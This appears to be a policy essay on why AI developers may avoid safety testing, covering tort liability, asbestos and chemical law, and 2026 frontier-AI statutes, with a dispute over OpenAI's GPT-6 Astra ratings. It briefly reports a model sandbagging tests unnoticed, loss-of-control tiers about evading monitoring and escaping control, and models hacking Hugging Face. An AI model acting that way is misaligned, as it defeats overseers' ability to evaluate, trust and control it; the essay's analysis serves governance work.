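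The conclusion holds for a health service, which did not create the disease and can spend the money on something else, but not for a developer. If the landlord's carbon monoxide detector is unreliable, she cannot justify running the boiler by saying that nobody can tell whether it leaks. She has to get a better detector or turn the boiler off, because her duty is to avoid poisoning her tenants, and the detector was only a means to that.

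Even a weak test can be worth its cost. With the invented figures used earlier, $1 million of tests that caught 80% of dangerous models were worth buying if the chance of danger was above 1 in 8,000. Tests that caught only 8% would still be worth buying if the chance was above 1 in 800, as long as a clean result did not make the developer less careful.

A duty to build better tests is more demanding, and it cannot require a test that is impossible to build. But testers have often improved their tests, as OpenAI and AISI did when models reached the top scores. Developers could also share the cost, since all of them could use a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon. It would be unfair to expect a small company to invent such a test alone.

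When no adequate test exists yet, a developer can take precautions in case the danger is real. OpenAI did this when it restricted work on Astra before it was sure of the result, and Anthropic says it adds the relevant safeguards when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. This approach is similar to Guerrero's advice about uncertain moral status and has the same drawback, which is that caution is a needless burden when the model is harmless. Astra's monitors, for instance, sometimes interrupt legitimate work. This burden gives developers a good reason to fund better tests, since a test that could show a model is harmless would let them drop unnecessary precautions.

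### Tests as cover

A shipowner who plans to sail no matter what an inspector finds may still want an inspection, because he can show the certificate to his passengers and later to a court. A developer can use tests of its AI models in the same way. Such tests may be worse than none, because people who would have been wary of an untested model may trust one with a long safety report.

Tests can make a model look safer than it is without anyone planning it. Bova and colleagues describe how staff with a tight deadline may dismiss a correct early warning as a false alarm and then spend their remaining effort on new tests to justify the dismissal. A developer can also mislead people by reporting risks only after it has added safeguards, when nobody knows how well the safeguards will hold.

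OpenAI's treatment of Astra does not fit this description well. The company published its highest danger rating and reported its cyber results for a version with fewer restrictions than most users get. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the planned launch, so at least some of its tests could still change a nearly final decision.

A large number of tests can nevertheless distract people from a missing one. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law that requires developers to follow their own published safety policies. In May, OpenAI published a policy to rate each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of human control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published these ratings for any of its major models since then, including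 Astra. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law, and it did publish extensive results under its older framework. But that framework has no category for loss of control, so readers of a long report on Astra could easily have missed that the rating was absent.

Testing is less likely to serve as cover for a launch if the developer decides beforehand which result would stop the launch and gives the final say to someone who does not gain from launching. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found weaknesses on both points. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to the decision to release.

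## Whether liability for what one knows discourages looking

A developer that has no procedure for acting on a bad test result may also have a legal reason to avoid getting one. If its model hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can demand the company's internal records, and a written prediction of the harm would be among the most damaging evidence they could find. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, is meant to make companies more careful, but it may also discourage them from looking for risks.

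### Paying for what one knew

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm is about to sell a product that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the firm sells it, strangers suffer $100 million of harm. A test that always finds the danger costs $1 million, and removing the danger costs $40 million.

Testing costs the firm $5 million on average, which is $1 million for the test plus a 10% chance of a $40 million repair. Not testing costs strangers $10 million on average, so the test is well worth doing. But if courts make the firm pay only for dangers it knew about, the firm saves $5 million by not testing, much as the insured shipowner gained by not inspecting his ship.

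American tort law is more complex than this, because most claims rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and a firm can be negligent for failing to find something out. But knowledge still makes a lawsuit more expensive, because juries can award punitive damages, extra sums meant to punish, against a firm that consciously disregarded a risk.

Liability for what a firm knows worries careful firms too, because test results are often ambiguous. An engineer may write a memo about a danger that her colleagues, for good reasons, consider unlikely. If the harm then happens, a jury will read the memo knowing how things turned out, whereas a firm that never ran the test would have no such memo for a jury to read.

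### Asbestos and other toxic products

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation for 33 years and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturers, none of which had tested how its products affected insulation workers. The court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field. It must keep up with the science and test its products, and it must do more research the more dangerous they might be.

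After *Borel*, a manufacturer could not excuse itself by saying it had not read the medical journals. But the ruling helped people less if researchers had not studied their illness. Borel's lawyers could show that asbestos causes disease because doctors had been studying asbestos workers since the 1920s.

For many chemicals, nobody has done this research. Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that the law rewarded manufacturers for not testing, because a victim has to prove that the chemical caused her illness. The manufacturer is usually in the best position to do the research, and if it does none, she will probably lose. A duty to test is little use to her if she can't show what the missing test would have found. Suppose that without the firm's test, victims can prove their case only one time in five. Not testing then costs the firm $2 million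 on average, which is still less than the $5 million testing costs.

The Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 American law, requires companies to report promptly any information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk, but a company that never looks for risks has nothing to report. In the early 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency capped the fines for companies that admitted to overdue reports, and companies submitted thousands of them. Many companies had therefore been testing their chemicals and withholding the results. This suggests that fear of liability may discourage disclosure more than it discourages looking, although nobody can count the studies that companies never began.

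For decades the agency also had trouble ordering new tests, because it first had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, which is hard to do without tests. Congress made it easier to order tests in 2016.

The European Union instead made the data a condition of sale. Under its REACH regulation of 2006, a company generally may not make or import a tonne or more of a chemical per year unless it registers safety data, and larger quantities require more data. Officials call this principle "no data, no market". The European Chemicals Agency has still found important information missing from many of the files it checked. But a company that stays ignorant now risks losing its right to sell the chemical, whereas it would have saved money under the rule Wagner criticised.

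### Ramakrishnan's argument about AI

The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks that AI developers face the same bad incentive. He still defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits over AI. It is broad enough to cover whatever a general-purpose model does, including escaping while a company is using it internally, which the special rules for defective products may not cover. It also takes account of a model's benefits to people other than its developer. The developer earns only part of the value of those benefits, so making it pay for all of the harm could deter releases that are worthwhile overall.

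Companies already have commercial reasons not to investigate their products, since bad results can damage their reputations, and Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits add to these reasons. A developer can show a jury its test records to prove that it was careful, but the same records may help the victim prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the risk. Regulators can demand information from makers of chemicals and cars, but he thinks AI developers have had much less of this pressure. He accepts that they do not act purely out of self-interest, but thinks it unwise to assume that they are much more selfless than other manufacturers.

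He finds this especially troubling in AI because society depends heavily on developers for knowledge of the risks. Most of the leading experts and the most advanced models are inside a few companies, and some of the worst dangers are still poorly understood. Learning more about them may be the most urgent task in governing AI, and tort law discourages the only people well placed to do it.

Ramakrishnan argues from incentives and from the history of other dangerous products. He does not show that any AI developer has skipped a test for fear of being sued, and some of the first lawsuits over chatbots give developers a reason to test more. Several complaints blaming OpenAI's GPT-4o for a suicide or a killing allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch before a Google model. In one of these cases, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly,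 including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Whoever is right, a developer facing such a lawsuit is in a stronger position if it tested thoroughly than if it skipped tests.

Industry custom can have the same effect. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts usually treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Once several leading developers test for biological dangers, a similar company that doesn't test becomes easier to sue.

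But this helps only victims who can connect their injury to a particular model. A family may have a record of what a chatbot told their son, but someone whose bank password is stolen by a hacker may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. So the incentive to stay ignorant is probably strongest for the dangers that are hardest to trace, such as misuse by criminals, and these include many of the dangers developers most need to look for.

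### Whether strict liability would remove the incentive

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was. This rule is attractive because developers gain less from ignorance. A developer that must pay for the harm from a hidden danger anyway would rather find the danger while there is still time to remove it.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil favors strict liability for advanced AI. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence cases depend on finding a precaution that the developer should have taken, and that for some AI failures there is none, because current science can neither predict nor prevent them. Weil also points out that a victim must prove both that the developer should have tested more and that more testing would have prevented her injury. The second is difficult to prove when nobody can trace how the model came to behave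 as it did. Wagner saw the same difficulty for victims of untested chemicals.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent if too much risk remains. A developer that told a jury it had no way to predict or prevent its model's dangerous behaviour would risk punitive damages. He adds that courts often relax the rules of proof when a defendant was clearly careless. In one well-known case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Courts also relaxed the rules in asbestos cases, where many cancer victims could not otherwise have won against any manufacturer. They might do the same for a victim of an untested model, but a developer deciding whether to test cannot be sure that they will.

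Ramakrishnan also doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages and encourage juries to award more for pain and suffering. And since victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, proof that the model caused the harm would be even more damaging. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that a hacker used it. If it publishes the weights, victims will often be unable to prove which model the hacker used. The developer therefore has a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Under strict liability, it would not even have to worry that a jury might call that choice careless, as it would under a negligence rule.

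The example of the product with the $1 million test shows when each side is right. Costs are in millions of dollars and exclude punitive damages.

| What the firm must pay for | Average cost to the firm if it does not test | Average cost to the firm if it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only dangers it knew about | 0 | 5 |
| All harm, but victims of an untested product can prove their case only one time in five | 2 | 5 |
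| All harm, and victims can always prove their case | 10 | 5 |
| The same, but the firm has only $30 million | 3 | 4 |

Strict liability makes testing worthwhile in the third row, where victims can prove what happened and the firm can pay. In the last row, testing isn't worthwhile because the firm would sell the product unrepaired even if it found the danger. Going bankrupt would cost it $30 million, less than the $40 million repair.

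Bankruptcy is a serious problem for any liability rule, because the worst AI accidents could cost more than any developer could pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose one of three sets of safety measures:

- a basic set for $10 million, which cuts the chance to 1%
- an advanced set for $50 million, which cuts it to 0.5%
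- a comprehensive set for $200 million, which cuts it to 0.1%

Under strict liability, the developer can lose at most $5 billion. Moving from the basic to the advanced set would save it $25 million in expected losses but cost $40 million, so it would stop at the basic set, even though the advanced set would prevent another $1 billion of expected harm.

Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule does better because a developer that takes enough care may not have to pay at all. On his figures, this would make the advanced set worth buying if a court would accept it as reasonable care, since it would cost $50 million in all, compared with $60 million for the basic set and the liability that goes with it. But the comprehensive set costs $200 million, so a developer interested only in money would not buy it even if it guaranteed winning in court. It would still be worth having, because it prevents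 $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced set for an extra $150 million.

This is a good reason to accept his conclusion that lawsuits are not enough. He thinks the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks and give independent people the power to check that they do it properly, before anyone is hurt. He was more cautious in 2024, when he wrote that direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says they are emerging.

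### What the law requires in December 2026

European law comes closest to what Ramakrishnan wants. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. The Act presumes that this duty covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

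A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. Developers that follow it are expected to run state-of-the-art tests, make a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities, and usually use independent outside testers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, but is also bound by Article 55. Under the Code, developers send full reports to the Commission's AI Office but may publish much less, so a developer that has published nothing about biological tests has not necessarily broken the rules.

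American state laws mainly require developers to follow rules they wrote themselves. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The central duty, according to the official digest published by CalMatters, is to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but the law prescribes no particular test. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

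New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

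| | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer test? | Must it follow its own framework? | Outside check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Yes, with state-of-the-art methods | Yes, if it signed the Code | Usually, if it signed the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | As its own framework provides | Yes | Not required | $1 million per violation |
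| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | As its own framework provides | Yes | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, with framework and audits from January 2028 | As its own framework provides | Yes | Yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

A developer could hardly publish a framework in which it refused to look for dangers, but it could commit to looking in a way that finds very little. An auditor in Illinois would then check only whether the developer had kept that commitment.

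The state laws may also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026 he signed another order, which set up a government review of new frontier models that is voluntary for developers.

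Some of the state duties share the weakness of the American chemical law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, a developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A developer that does not watch its models closely may never learn enough to trigger this duty.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to fill this gap by requiring companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and that its request came a month after its models had hacked Hugging Face. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, warned that expensive monitoring rules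 could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he said the rules might be necessary anyway. The law's main duties now apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so his warning would matter more if California extended them to start-ups.

### The complaint about GPT-6 Astra

The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-6 Astra without the risk ratings described in OpenAI's own policy. According to Forlini, the ratings were also missing for GPT-5.6 and an earlier preview of it.

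The policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes three tiers of risk each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the lowest tier for loss of control, a model deceives people only in narrow situations when someone prompts it to. In the middle tier, it works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring. In the highest, it outperforms the best experts and can hide attempts to escape human control. The framework has no tiers yet for the fourth category, harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can often handle better by monitoring how people use a model after release.

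OpenAI replied that an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. This does not answer the complaint very convincingly, because the newer document states that it is OpenAI's framework for the purposes of the California law, which makes it the one OpenAI has to follow.

The wording of the document gives OpenAI a better defence. In it, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and does not clearly promise to publish a tier for every model. But OpenAI also says that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model. If OpenAI did rate Astra for loss of control, it is hard to see why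 it left out the result. If it did not, it would have to explain why a rating was inappropriate or impracticable for a model it considered so dangerous in other ways.

The complaint is more about missing ratings than missing tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users and evades monitoring, and includes outside evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research. Readers can work out the cyberattack rating themselves, because the highest tier's description closely matches the older policy's definition of Critical, the level OpenAI gave Astra. The older policy also covers AI self-improvement, which is one part of loss of control.

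They cannot do the same for the rest of loss of control. The middle tier requires a model to evade detection reliably across a variety of tests. Astra can underperform in tests unnoticed, which sounds like that tier, but only OpenAI is in a good position to judge whether Astra meets the full requirement, and the rating would have committed the company to an answer.

In a similar dispute earlier that year, in February, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the group had misread the framework, which OpenAI had written itself, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

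Making developers liable for breaking their promises also gives them an incentive to write vaguely. A developer that promises a specific rating for every model can break the law by missing one, while a developer that promises to assess risks "as appropriate" can hardly break it. Liability for what a firm knows can similarly discourage it from learning more. Although the fines may be too small to matter to a large company, its lawyers will probably still care about them.

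### Possible remedies

Requiring tests is the most direct remedy, because it removes the developer's gain from not testing. A law that lists specific tests will soon be out of date, since those tests stop being adequate for the best models. A law that requires state-of-the-art testing, as European law does, leaves more room for argument over what counts as compliance. The fine also has to exceed what the developer saves by not testing. When victims could rarely prove their case, the firm with the $1 million test saved $3 million by staying ignorant, so a $1 million fine would not have deterred it.

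A company has less control over outside testers and finds it harder to suppress their findings. But Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the main independent testing organisations, and may still own shares in those developers. These organisations also have a reason not to offend the developers, because they depend on them for access to models. A legal right of access would reduce this dependence. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and does not let payment depend on the result. However, its auditors examine whether a company complied with the law and need not test the model themselves.

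Lawmakers could also protect developers that look for dangers in good faith. American courts generally do not let a victim use a repair made after an accident as proof that the owner had been negligent, partly because allowing it might discourage repairs. A legislature could likewise rule out punitive damages over a danger that a developer found, promptly reported to a regulator and took reasonable steps to reduce. The Illinois law offers a more modest protection by exempting incident reports and internal risk assessments from public records requests.

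But this kind of protection removes only the penalty for knowing. A firm that is liable only for dangers it knew about would still save the cost of testing and repairs by not looking. If the protection were so broad that the firm could find a danger, do nothing and keep the evidence out of court, victims would be worse off than before. Such protection works best alongside a duty to test, where it gives firms a reason to test honestly and share the results.

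A liability shield can favor developers that don't look for risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means ignoring a risk one is aware of, so a developer that had tested its model and found a danger could lose the shield, while one that had published a weak protocol and learned nothing would probably keep it.

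Wagner proposed the opposite approach. If a manufacturer had not done basic safety tests, courts would presume that its product had caused the victim's illness unless it proved otherwise. In the example, the untested product would then cost the firm $10 million on average, so it would test. Ramakrishnan suggests related rules for AI. A developer that harmed someone could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired independent evaluators could be personally liable, even if they might otherwise have kept their wealth when the company went bankrupt.

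A presumption of this kind is harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. If a terrorist could have used any of six models, it would be unfair to presume that each of them caused the attack. The rule would also help victims only after a disaster had happened.

It makes more sense to presume the worst before release, as OpenAI did with Astra when it could not rule out Critical capability. If a developer has not tested a powerful model for a particular danger, a law could require the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. Developers would then have a commercial reason to test. As with REACH, somebody would have to check the quality of the tests, since a developer could otherwise avoid the safeguards with a careless test.
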